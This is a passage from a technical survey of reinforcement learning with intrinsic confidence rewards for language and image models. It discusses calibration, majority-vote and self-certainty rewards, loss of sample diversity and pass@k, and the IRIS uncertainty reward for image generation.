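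Amplifying a model's most common answer can improve accuracy while damaging calibration. Suppose the most common answer makes up 60% of the model's samples on each of 100 problems and is right on 60 of them. On the other 40 problems, the right answer makes up 20% of the samples. Training then gives all the probability to the most common answer on each problem. The expected accuracy of a single sample rises from 44% to 60%, but the model's confidence in its most common answer rises from 60% to 100%, even though that answer is still right on only 60 problems.

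| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with the most common answer | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 44% | 60% |
| ECE of the most common answer | 0 | 0.40 |

The model's most common answer is right on exactly the same problems as before, but a benchmark that scores single samples would show a gain of 16 points. The model was perfectly calibrated before, and now it is completely certain but 60% accurate.

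### Gains from wrongly answered problems

Training that makes a model more certain of wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained the same model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. During this training, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly. The model must already have been close to producing the right answer on both, and a general push toward certainty may have been enough to make it do so. The experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but two favourable test problems can't show how common it is.

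He et al. sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained on these problems with a majority-vote reward. After 100 steps, the majority vote was still wrong on all 32 problems, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

The model can't have learned correct solutions from these rewards. As with other early gains, the improvement probably came from better formatting and length. The test score could therefore rise even as the model became extremely overconfident on the training problems, where its samples increasingly agreed on answers that were all wrong.

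### Intuitor's separation test

Zhao and colleagues present evidence that Intuitor makes confidence a better guide to correctness. They compared the self-certainty of right and wrong responses on MATH500 using a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the responses together and checks whether the right ones tend to rank higher. The separation was larger after Intuitor training than after GRPO with true answers. They conclude that the model showed no signs of reward hacking.

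In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reported very different results from training on the same reward. Qwen3-1.7B changed as follows:

| Update | Self-certainty | Token entropy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.03 | 0.096 | 73.4% |
| 80 | 61.54 | 0.028 | 0% |

Between updates 20 and 40, the self-certainty of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 33.29 to 35.98, while its entropy fell from 0.072 to 0.016 and its accuracy fell to zero.

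The two sets of results are compatible because the Mann–Whitney test compares only how scores rank, so adding ten to every self-certainty score would leave its result unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found higher self-certainty overall after training. Self-certainty also isn't a probability, so we can't tell whether a score of 61.54 is too high unless we know how often answers with that score are right.

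The test also pools responses to different questions, so a model can score well just by being more certain on easy problems than on hard ones. But GRPO compares only answers to the same question.

Even good separation between answers to the same question may not last. The October paper proves this with a small artificial policy that writes two tokens. The first token is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The distribution for the second token is uniform after B, more peaked after C and most peaked after W, so self-certainty is lowest for B and highest for W. Training shifts probability toward the first tokens with higher self-certainty. The table applies the paper's formulas at the start, at the point of highest accuracy, and later in training.

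| Stage | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) | Expected self-certainty | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.74 | 99% |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% | 1.03 | 50% |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% | 2.10 | 3% |

At the start of training, self-certainty separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, because the one misleading answer is very rare. Training makes that answer common, and self-certainty is then nearly always higher for the wrong answer. The policy has a single adjustable parameter and no KL penalty, so the proof shows only that this can happen. Still, it shows why a separation test at one checkpoint can't establish that self-certainty will remain reliable during further training.

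The experiments also differed in the number of updates and the problems per update. Both used one pass through the MATH training problems, but Zhao and colleagues made 58 updates with 128 problems each, while the October runs were set for 115 updates with 64 each. The extra updates can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, while in the October run its entropy had nearly vanished by update 40.

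An accuracy of exactly zero also suggests that the model's responses no longer contained an answer the grader could read, or that they ran past the 3,072-token limit. The validation set had nearly 5,000 problems, and a model that was only overconfident should still have solved some of the easy ones.

Another example from the October paper looks more like ordinary overconfidence. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. At update 20, the Intuitor-trained model solved it in 2,691 tokens. At update 115, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It then checked the incomplete list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer after 3,641 tokens. Its mean self-certainty on the problem had risen from 93.74 to 101.60. (These scores are probably higher than those in the table because the test used a temperature of 0.6,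 which enlarges the differences between logits.)

### Measured calibration under confidence rewards

Few studies have measured the calibration error of models trained on their own confidence. The most direct 2026 comparison, in an appendix to *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), covers published checkpoints trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems with self-certainty, entropy minimization, majority voting or a related method called Co-rewarding. All of these methods improved accuracy somewhat over the base models, but calibration remained relatively poor. Training may not have caused this, since the base models may have been poorly calibrated too.

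An earlier study, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025), found improvements in some cases. It measured confidence by the top-two gap over the final answer. A frozen model generated ten candidate answers per question and ranked them by this gap. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the policy with PPO.

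| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 42.9% | 41.9% |

Phi-2's better calibration may come entirely from higher accuracy. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5, as one would expect if its average confidence had stayed near 80%.

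Gemma must have been underconfident on ARC Easy, so raising its confidence improved its calibration. It was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most three points of its 16% ECE. Confidence training can therefore help an underconfident model. The frozen scorer probably also limited the effect of this training. The choice of algorithm mattered too. Training Gemma directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model, worsened its ECE on ARC Easy to 18.8%.

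### Overconfidence from correctness rewards

A reward for right answers can also cause overconfidence. Suppose a model's evidence leaves a 70% chance that the answer is "yes" and a 30% chance that it is "no". Pretraining maximizes the average log-probability of the observed answer, which is highest when the model assigns 70% to "yes". If the model outputs "yes" with probability π, its average correctness reward is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π). This is highest at π = 1, so the best policy always outputs "yes".

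In tests of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and another reward-based method made the model overconfident.

Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They had removed some of the relevant passages to make many of the answers uncertain. The table compares a correctness reward with their proposed remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

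| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, the model's ECE of 0.37 equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as expected of a model that assigns about 100% confidence to nearly every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still better than the base model's, but only because its accuracy rose so much. On the six other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

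MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a university account of the work, says that standard reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. These figures support this claim only for tasks outside the training data.

### Adding a calibration score to the reward

In RLCR, the model writes an answer and then a confidence q between zero and one. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

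where c is one if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, the average reward is 0.25 for a stated confidence of 50% and 0 for 100%. If it is 20%, the average reward is 0.04 for a stated confidence of 20% and −0.60 for 100%. A reward based only on correctness would be the same whatever confidence the model stated.

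An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid it completely by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty must also be bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, which is less than the zero a model would earn for a deliberately wrong answer.

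On mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 under correctness-only training to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% instead of 72.9%). Part of the benefit comes from having the model analyze its own uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Calibration is still weak on unfamiliar tasks, where an ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but remains a large error.

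Later attempts to use this kind of reward have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned run on Qwen3-14B in which average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps. Accuracy varied between 69% and 81%, and ECE mostly just moved in the opposite direction. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found that a Brier reward improved calibration on factual questions similar to the training data, but not on GSM8K, where ECE was 33.3%, compared with 32.2% for the base model. Training the model to state an uncertainty estimate based on its entropy reduced the GSM8K figure to 3.2%. This method uses entropy to inform what the model reports, whereas a confidence reward trains the model to lower its entropy.

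*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause of such failures. During standard training of this kind, the model sampled few distinct confidence values per question. GRPO can only choose among the sampled values, so it has little to choose from if they are all "90%". Standard training also improved the ECE while worsening the AUROC, so the stated numbers became more accurate on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wider range of values improved both measures.

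RLCR also requires the true answer to every training question, a requirement that confidence rewards were meant to remove. If a majority vote replaced the true answer in the formula, the model would learn to state the probability that its answer matches the vote. When all its samples give the same wrong answer, it would earn the most reward by stating 100% confidence.

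## Lost diversity and exploration

Training on confidence makes a model's samples more alike. They can lose variety in wording, solution method or final answer, and some of these losses do much more harm than others.

### Four measures of diversity

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distributions are, so it counts a choice between two synonyms the same way as a choice between two answers. Counting the distinct final answers in a set of samples ignores wording, but counting distinct solution methods takes more judgement. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to decide whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem took the same mathematical approach.

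The fourth measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Since p is unknown in practice, Yue, Chen and colleagues generate n samples and count the c correct ones in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They then calculate the share of possible sets of k drawn from the n samples that include at least one correct sample. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

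Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. A model reaches 12 by methods P and Q, with probability 0.15 each, and reaches 14 by a mistaken method R with probability 0.70. Each method has 100 equally likely wordings. The table compares this model with three narrower versions of it.

| Version | Entropy over outputs | Methods | Answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.42 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 99.7% |
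| One wording per method | 0.82 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 99.7% |
| Method P only | 4.61 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Method R only | 4.61 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the extra wordings cuts the entropy by 85% but leaves pass@16 unchanged. The last two versions have the same entropy and the same number of methods and answers, but one is always right and the other is always wrong.

Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, so pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a model solves one problem with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.1, its average pass@1 is 35% and its average pass@16 is 91%. If training then moves all the probability to the most common answer, which is right on the first problem and wrong on the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

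A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random answers would have a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing is much less of a problem on math problems without answer choices. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that their base model got right less than 5% of the time, and found valid reasoning in at least one solution to 24 of them.

### What a group of samples can teach

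A policy gradient can reinforce only what the model has sampled. For a training group of k samples, pass@k is therefore the chance that the group contains at least one correct answer to reinforce. With eight samples, this chance is 57% when each sample has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, but only 8% when p = 0.01.

Training on correctness also needs at least one wrong answer in the group, since equal rewards give no advantages. The chance that a group of K answers is mixed is

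1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

For K = 8, the chance that a prompt provides a signal is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. As a policy becomes more certain, fewer prompts provide a signal, whether its answers are right or wrong.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. By then, responses had grown to the token limit, and the share with a readable final answer had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around that time, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero. A confidence reward would still have produced updates, but they might only have favored some wrong answers over others.

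Confidence and correctness rewards differ most when a right answer is still present but rare. If one of eight samples is right and the other seven agree on a wrong answer, a correctness reward gives the right sample an advantage of +2.65, while a majority-vote reward gives it −2.65. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for this kind of failure, in which training on a wrong consensus drives out the right answer.

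For problems with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that sampling more answers makes the vote more stable but can't correct a wrong majority. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4, the paper's bound puts the chance of a wrong vote at 72% or more with 64 samples and over 99% with 256.

Experimental results are consistent with this. When He and colleagues trained a model with majority-vote rewards, it collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Yue and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, and pass@128 improved when they raised the number of samples from 8 to 32. They stopped the 32-sample run early to save computation, which may explain some of the improvement.

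Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH500 problems with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a majority-vote method, and measured how often the samples included a correct answer when the majority was wrong. This share fell from 45.1% of such problems at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105. The set of problems with a wrong majority also changes during training, and if the easier ones leave it first, the share would fall even without any loss of diversity. The fall isn't inevitable, since the share rose from 45.3% to 55.5% when the researchers added a reward for novel reasoning and other measures to preserve variety.

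### Covariance and the fall in entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain when an update lowers entropy. The argument starts from the gradient of entropy with respect to a logit, which is −p(v)(log p(v) + H). If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v), then

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v) (log p(v) + H) Δz(v) = −Cov( log p(v), Δz(v) ).

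The second step works because the average of log p(v) is −H. Entropy therefore falls when the update mainly raises the logits of options that are already probable.

An ordinary policy gradient with learning rate η changes the logit of action a by η π(a) A(a), where A is the advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a) A(a) ).

The natural policy gradient, which accounts for how much each parameter affects the distribution, gives −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)) instead. Both results assume that every action has its own independent logit, which isn't true of a neural network.

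The table's example has three answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It uses the ordinary policy gradient, where each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward.

| Reward | Advantages | Entropy change, divided by η |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, if the 0.6 answer is right | +0.40, −0.60, −0.60 | −0.081 |
| Correctness, if the 0.3 answer is right | −0.30, +0.70, −0.30 | +0.057 |
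| Correctness, if the 0.1 answer is right | −0.10, −0.10, +0.90 | +0.024 |
| Majority vote | +0.40, −0.60, −0.60 | −0.081 |
| Log-probability | +0.39, −0.31, −1.40 | −0.082 |

In this example, a correctness reward raises entropy whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong, while majority-vote and log-probability rewards lower it regardless of which answer is right.

Cui and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve resembled the fall in entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy, and suggested the reason is that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than is used in practice. The two results may be compatible, since two curves can share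 a long-term trend even if their step-to-step fluctuations don't match.

Entropy can fall for reasons other than the reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping can change entropy even when rewards are random. The upper limit on the probability ratio lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training. Some of the entropy loss in a model rewarded for its own certainty would therefore probably happen under any reward.

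### The fitted curve

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy H and validation accuracy R under correctness rewards:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 50% at zero entropy. Across runs with 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

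The runs used no KL penalty or other control on entropy, and Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that ranking several algorithms by entropy did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy or pass@64. A curve that fits one kind of training well doesn't show that changing entropy by other means would change accuracy.

### Which parts apply to confidence rewards

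The covariance formula holds for any source of advantages. If the reward is an output's log-probability, the advantage is log π(y) + H, and the covariance in the natural-gradient formula is the variance of log π(y). A variance can't be negative, so to first order entropy always falls unless all possible outputs are equally probable. With the ordinary policy gradient, the corresponding term is Σ π(y)² (log π(y) + H)², which can't be negative either. Rewarding agreement with a majority vote also lowers the entropy of the final answers if the group is large enough to identify the most common one.

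Token entropy and self-certainty have no such guarantee, because they don't score the sampled token. In the earlier two-token example, rewarding low token entropy favoured the first token with probability 0.4 over the one with 0.6, which at first brings their probabilities closer together. Entropy still collapses in many real runs with these rewards, but the covariance formula alone doesn't prove that it must.

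Cui and colleagues take the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated, so it can safely favour its confident answers. This interpretation holds only if the reward is independent of the model. When the reward is the model's own log-probability, the covariance is positive even if every confident answer is wrong.

The fitted curve doesn't apply to confidence training either. It predicts the highest accuracy at zero entropy, but in confidence training accuracy often rises and then falls while entropy keeps declining, and no curve of this form can describe both the rise and the fall.

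### Pass@1 and pass@k without labels

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems of MATH500 with four label-free methods. EMPO comes from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* and rewards answers that agree in meaning. Co-Reward compares answers across rephrased questions, and ECHO combines entropy with confidence.

| Benchmark and measure | Before training | TTRL | EMPO | Co-Reward | ECHO |
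|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, pass@1 | 67.4% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| MATH500, pass@16 | 89.6% | 83.2% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 32.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 30.0% | 29.9% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 31.7% |

Pass@1 improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and pass@16 fell in 10. Most of the AIME differences amount to only a few problems, since each competition has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. TTRL's drop in pass@16 on MATH500 is clearer, at 6.4 points, or 32 problems. The original model scored 22 points higher there with sixteen attempts than with one, while the TTRL model scored only four points higher.

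The most extreme result came from training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems themselves. After TTRL, pass@1 and pass@16 were both 16.7%, so the model solved five problems every time and never solved the other 25. Pass@16 also fell on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, from 30.0% to 18.5%.

Larger models and training sets did better. After Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with TTRL on MATH500, its pass@16 rose slightly on all four mathematics benchmarks, including from 30.8% to 34.3% on AIME 2025. Majority-vote training therefore doesn't always reduce pass@k, at least over runs of this length.

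*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found that TTRL usually raised pass@1 but severely reduced pass@k. Optimizing pass@k directly, with majority votes in place of true answers, recovered only part of the loss because the method still treated correct minority answers as wrong.

### How much correctness rewards narrow a model

Correctness rewards can also reduce pass@k. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and kept 821 others for testing.

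| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points in pass@1 on the test problems and lost 4.4 in pass@256. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in many attempts. The version of it trained for correctness solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

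Lower entropy explains only part of this loss. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

Other kinds of reward also make models' outputs less diverse. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised rewards while making outputs steadily more similar in meaning and style.

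The causes of the loss seem to differ, however. For a single prompt in isolation, the exact policy gradient for a correctness reward can only raise the probability of a right answer, which also raises pass@k for every k. The losses in the table therefore probably come from updates on other prompts, which change the same network, or from chance in small groups. Rewarding agreement with a majority vote has both problems too, but it also directly lowers the probability of a right answer whenever the majority is wrong.

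*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) introduces a label-free method that gives softer rewards and prevents direct optimization of the final answer. In its tests, training with true answers preserved more variety in answers than the other label-free methods did, but only slightly more than this one. Severe narrowing therefore depends on which label-free reward is used and is not an inevitable result of training without labels.

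### When narrowing is useful

A user who asks a question once and uses the reply benefits from high pass@1, not from right answers the model might have given on another attempt. If the question has one right answer, this user also doesn't need the model to know several ways to reach it.

The best evidence for useful narrowing comes from He and colleagues, who applied TTRL to two mathematics models using the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

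| Model | Majority vote of 1,024 samples before training | Average accuracy of one sample after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

One sample from the trained model did better than a vote among 1,024 samples from the original. Training must therefore also have changed the most common answer from wrong to right on some problems, probably because training on one problem helped with others.

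He and colleagues conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems, but the comparison doesn't show this. The original model may already have produced right answers that lost the majority vote. Comparing the two models' pass@1,024 would be a better test. The gain isn't guaranteed either. When *JURY-RL* used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-7B on test problems, the model's scores on AIME 2024 and the AMC competition rose slightly and then fell below their starting level.

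Low entropy can be harmless when a model is trained with true answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model finished with 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's record of training runs, calls some low-entropy runs "productive sharpening" and describes another run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. It recommends reading entropy alongside validation results.

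Narrowing a model's outputs is much harder to justify when a user can check several attempts, for example by running software tests or a proof checker. Zhou and colleagues trained their smaller model on the AIME 2024 problems and tested it on the same problems. Its score with one attempt per problem rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but its score with 16 attempts and a reliable way to recognize a right answer fell from 32.4% to 16.7%.

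## Reversing the sign: rewarding uncertainty in image generation

Most intrinsic confidence rewards favour certainty, but IRIS (Chen et al., September 2025, revised January 2026) rewards an image model for being uncertain. It negates Intuitor's self-certainty score and keeps GRPO as the training algorithm.

### Where the idea came from

Chen and colleagues first trained two models with GRPO on external rewards and tracked their self-certainty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained for 5,000 steps on competition mathematics, with rewards for correct and well-formatted answers, and its self-certainty kept rising. Janus-Pro-1B trained for 1,000 steps with the sum of four image scores as its reward, and its self-certainty on image tokens fell. They concluded that less confident image models make images that earn higher rewards.

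Certainty could have fallen as a side effect of the improvement, so Janus-Pro was also trained on self-certainty alone, once to raise it and once to lower it. Raising it produced plain, uniform images, and lowering it produced images with more colour and detail.

Other work suggests why. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) found that token entropy is usually low in areas of solid colour and higher in objects and textures. In a clear sky, one patch nearly determines the next, while many patches could continue a piece of fur or foliage. A model can therefore become more certain by drawing larger areas of solid colour, such as sky. However, *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) found that the spatial pattern of entropy varies between prompts, with the subject standing out as uncertain when the prompt is complex.

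### What the minus sign does

In IRIS, Janus-Pro writes a short text description of the image and then generates the image tokens. The reward is negative self-certainty, summed over the text and image tokens. It reaches its maximum of zero only when the distribution is uniform at every step.

Under GRPO, changing the sign of a reward changes the sign of every advantage and nothing else. The mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so

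(−rᵢ − mean(−r)) / std(−r) = −(rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four images have self-certainties of 20, 22, 24 and 26, rewarding certainty gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Rewarding uncertainty reverses the signs, so the least certain image gets +1.34 and the most certain gets −1.34.

The first updates from the same samples are therefore exact opposites. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. For a small enough step, if one update raises a measure of image quality, the other must lower it by the same amount. After that, the two runs stop mirroring each other, because each policy generates its own samples and the penalty pulls both back toward the same starting model.

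The IRIS paper defines self-certainty with the wrong sign. It sets self-certainty equal to −KL(uniform || model) and then negates it to get the reward, which would reward certainty. This is probably a typo, since the paper's description of the method and its formula for the entropy version both imply the opposite sign, but anyone who copies the formula into code would train the model in the wrong direction.

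### Setup and results

For each prompt, the model generated eight descriptions and one image from each. Training ran for 800 steps with an effective batch size of eight, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The comparison method, T2I-R1, trains the same model on scores from four outside models: a model of human preferences, an object detector, a model that answers questions about images, and a larger model that judges whether the image matches the whole prompt. T2I-R1's official code used an older model's prompt format for Janus-Pro. Chen and colleagues corrected the format and retrained T2I-R1, so their results for it differ from the original figures.

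The evaluation used three benchmarks. GenEval has 553 prompts and uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. T2I-CompBench tests whether attributes and relations attach to the right objects. WISE has 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, time, space or science, and GPT-4o scores the images.

| Benchmark | 1B, start | 1B, IRIS | 1B, outside rewards | 7B, start | 7B, IRIS | 7B, outside rewards |
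|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| T2I-CompBench, complex prompts | 0.334 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.385 | 0.392 | 0.399 |
| T2I-CompBench, mean of six categories | 0.320 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.422 | 0.493 | 0.518 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The paper reports relative gains for the 1B model of 9.1% on GenEval, 13.3% on T2I-CompBench and 28.8% on WISE. The 7B model gained less, at 1.3%, 1.8% and 6.5%. The T2I-CompBench figures seem to cover only the complex prompts. The mean across all six of the benchmark's categories rose by 52% for the 1B model and by a still substantial 17% for the 7B model, mostly because the models matched colours, shapes and textures to the right objects more often.

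Some abilities didn't improve with IRIS. At 1B, the counting score stayed at 0.42 and the score for giving each of two objects its own colour stayed at 0.51, while outside rewards raised them to 0.50 and 0.63. The IRIS reward doesn't depend on the number of objects in the picture, whereas T2I-R1's detector checks it directly. IRIS did better than outside rewards on positions (0.66 against 0.64) and on physics prompts (0.46 against 0.40). Chen and colleagues argue that outside scores help mainly with what they measure, and that an intrinsic reward develops more general abilities. They say IRIS also leads in chemistry, but their table has it slightly behind, at 0.21 against 0.23.

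The table shows each trained model's best checkpoint between steps 100 and 800, chosen by its score on the same benchmarks the table reports. This favours both trained models over the starting model, which had only one checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint could explain the entire one-point gain at 7B.

The starting score for the 1B model is also low. *ScalingAR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.73 on GenEval for the same model without further training, above the 0.72 it reached with IRIS. Prompt formats and sampling settings could explain the difference, but so could the model's descriptions. Before training, it described an orange traffic light and a white toilet as two bracketed image captions, and a photo of a computer keyboard only as "A laptop keyboard in black and white". By step 400, its descriptions were specific and readable. Some of the gain may come from learning to write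 a usable description, much as early gains in mathematics came from learning to format an answer.

### Which tokens should be uncertain

The next experiments varied the reward separately for text and image tokens. Chen and colleagues judged the results with T2I-R1's four external scores, which IRIS does not use in training.

| Reward on text tokens | Reward on image tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
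| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Scores improved |
| Uncertainty | None | Little effect |
| Uncertainty | Certainty | Scores fell rapidly |
| None | Uncertainty | Similar at first, then a rapid decline after 200 steps |
| Certainty | Uncertainty | Worse than rewarding uncertainty on both |

The third row is weaker confirmation of the first than it appears. If the image tokens account for most of the differences in reward within a group, reversing the sign of their contribution reverses most of the advantages, so an early improvement in one run implies an early decline in the other.

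The fourth row is more surprising because training without a reward on the text made the images worse instead of better. Chen and colleagues explain that uncertainty in the text encourages varied descriptions, so the model explores more. This is plausible, but the experiment scored images and did not test whether varied descriptions caused the difference.

The experiments also varied only the reward and kept the, same set of tokens for the model to learn from. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a reward computed from image tokens also trains the preceding description. A detailed description probably leads to a detailed image, and a detailed image has uncertain tokens. The image reward could therefore work largely by selecting better descriptions. In another comparison, training without descriptions did consistently worse than the full method, which fits this explanation.

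### Forward and backward KL

Chen and colleagues also replaced negative self-certainty with entropy, which lowers backward KL instead of forward KL. Lowering forward KL gave higher scores when all other settings were the same. They say this is consistent with the finding that self-certainty is a better measure of confidence than entropy in language models.

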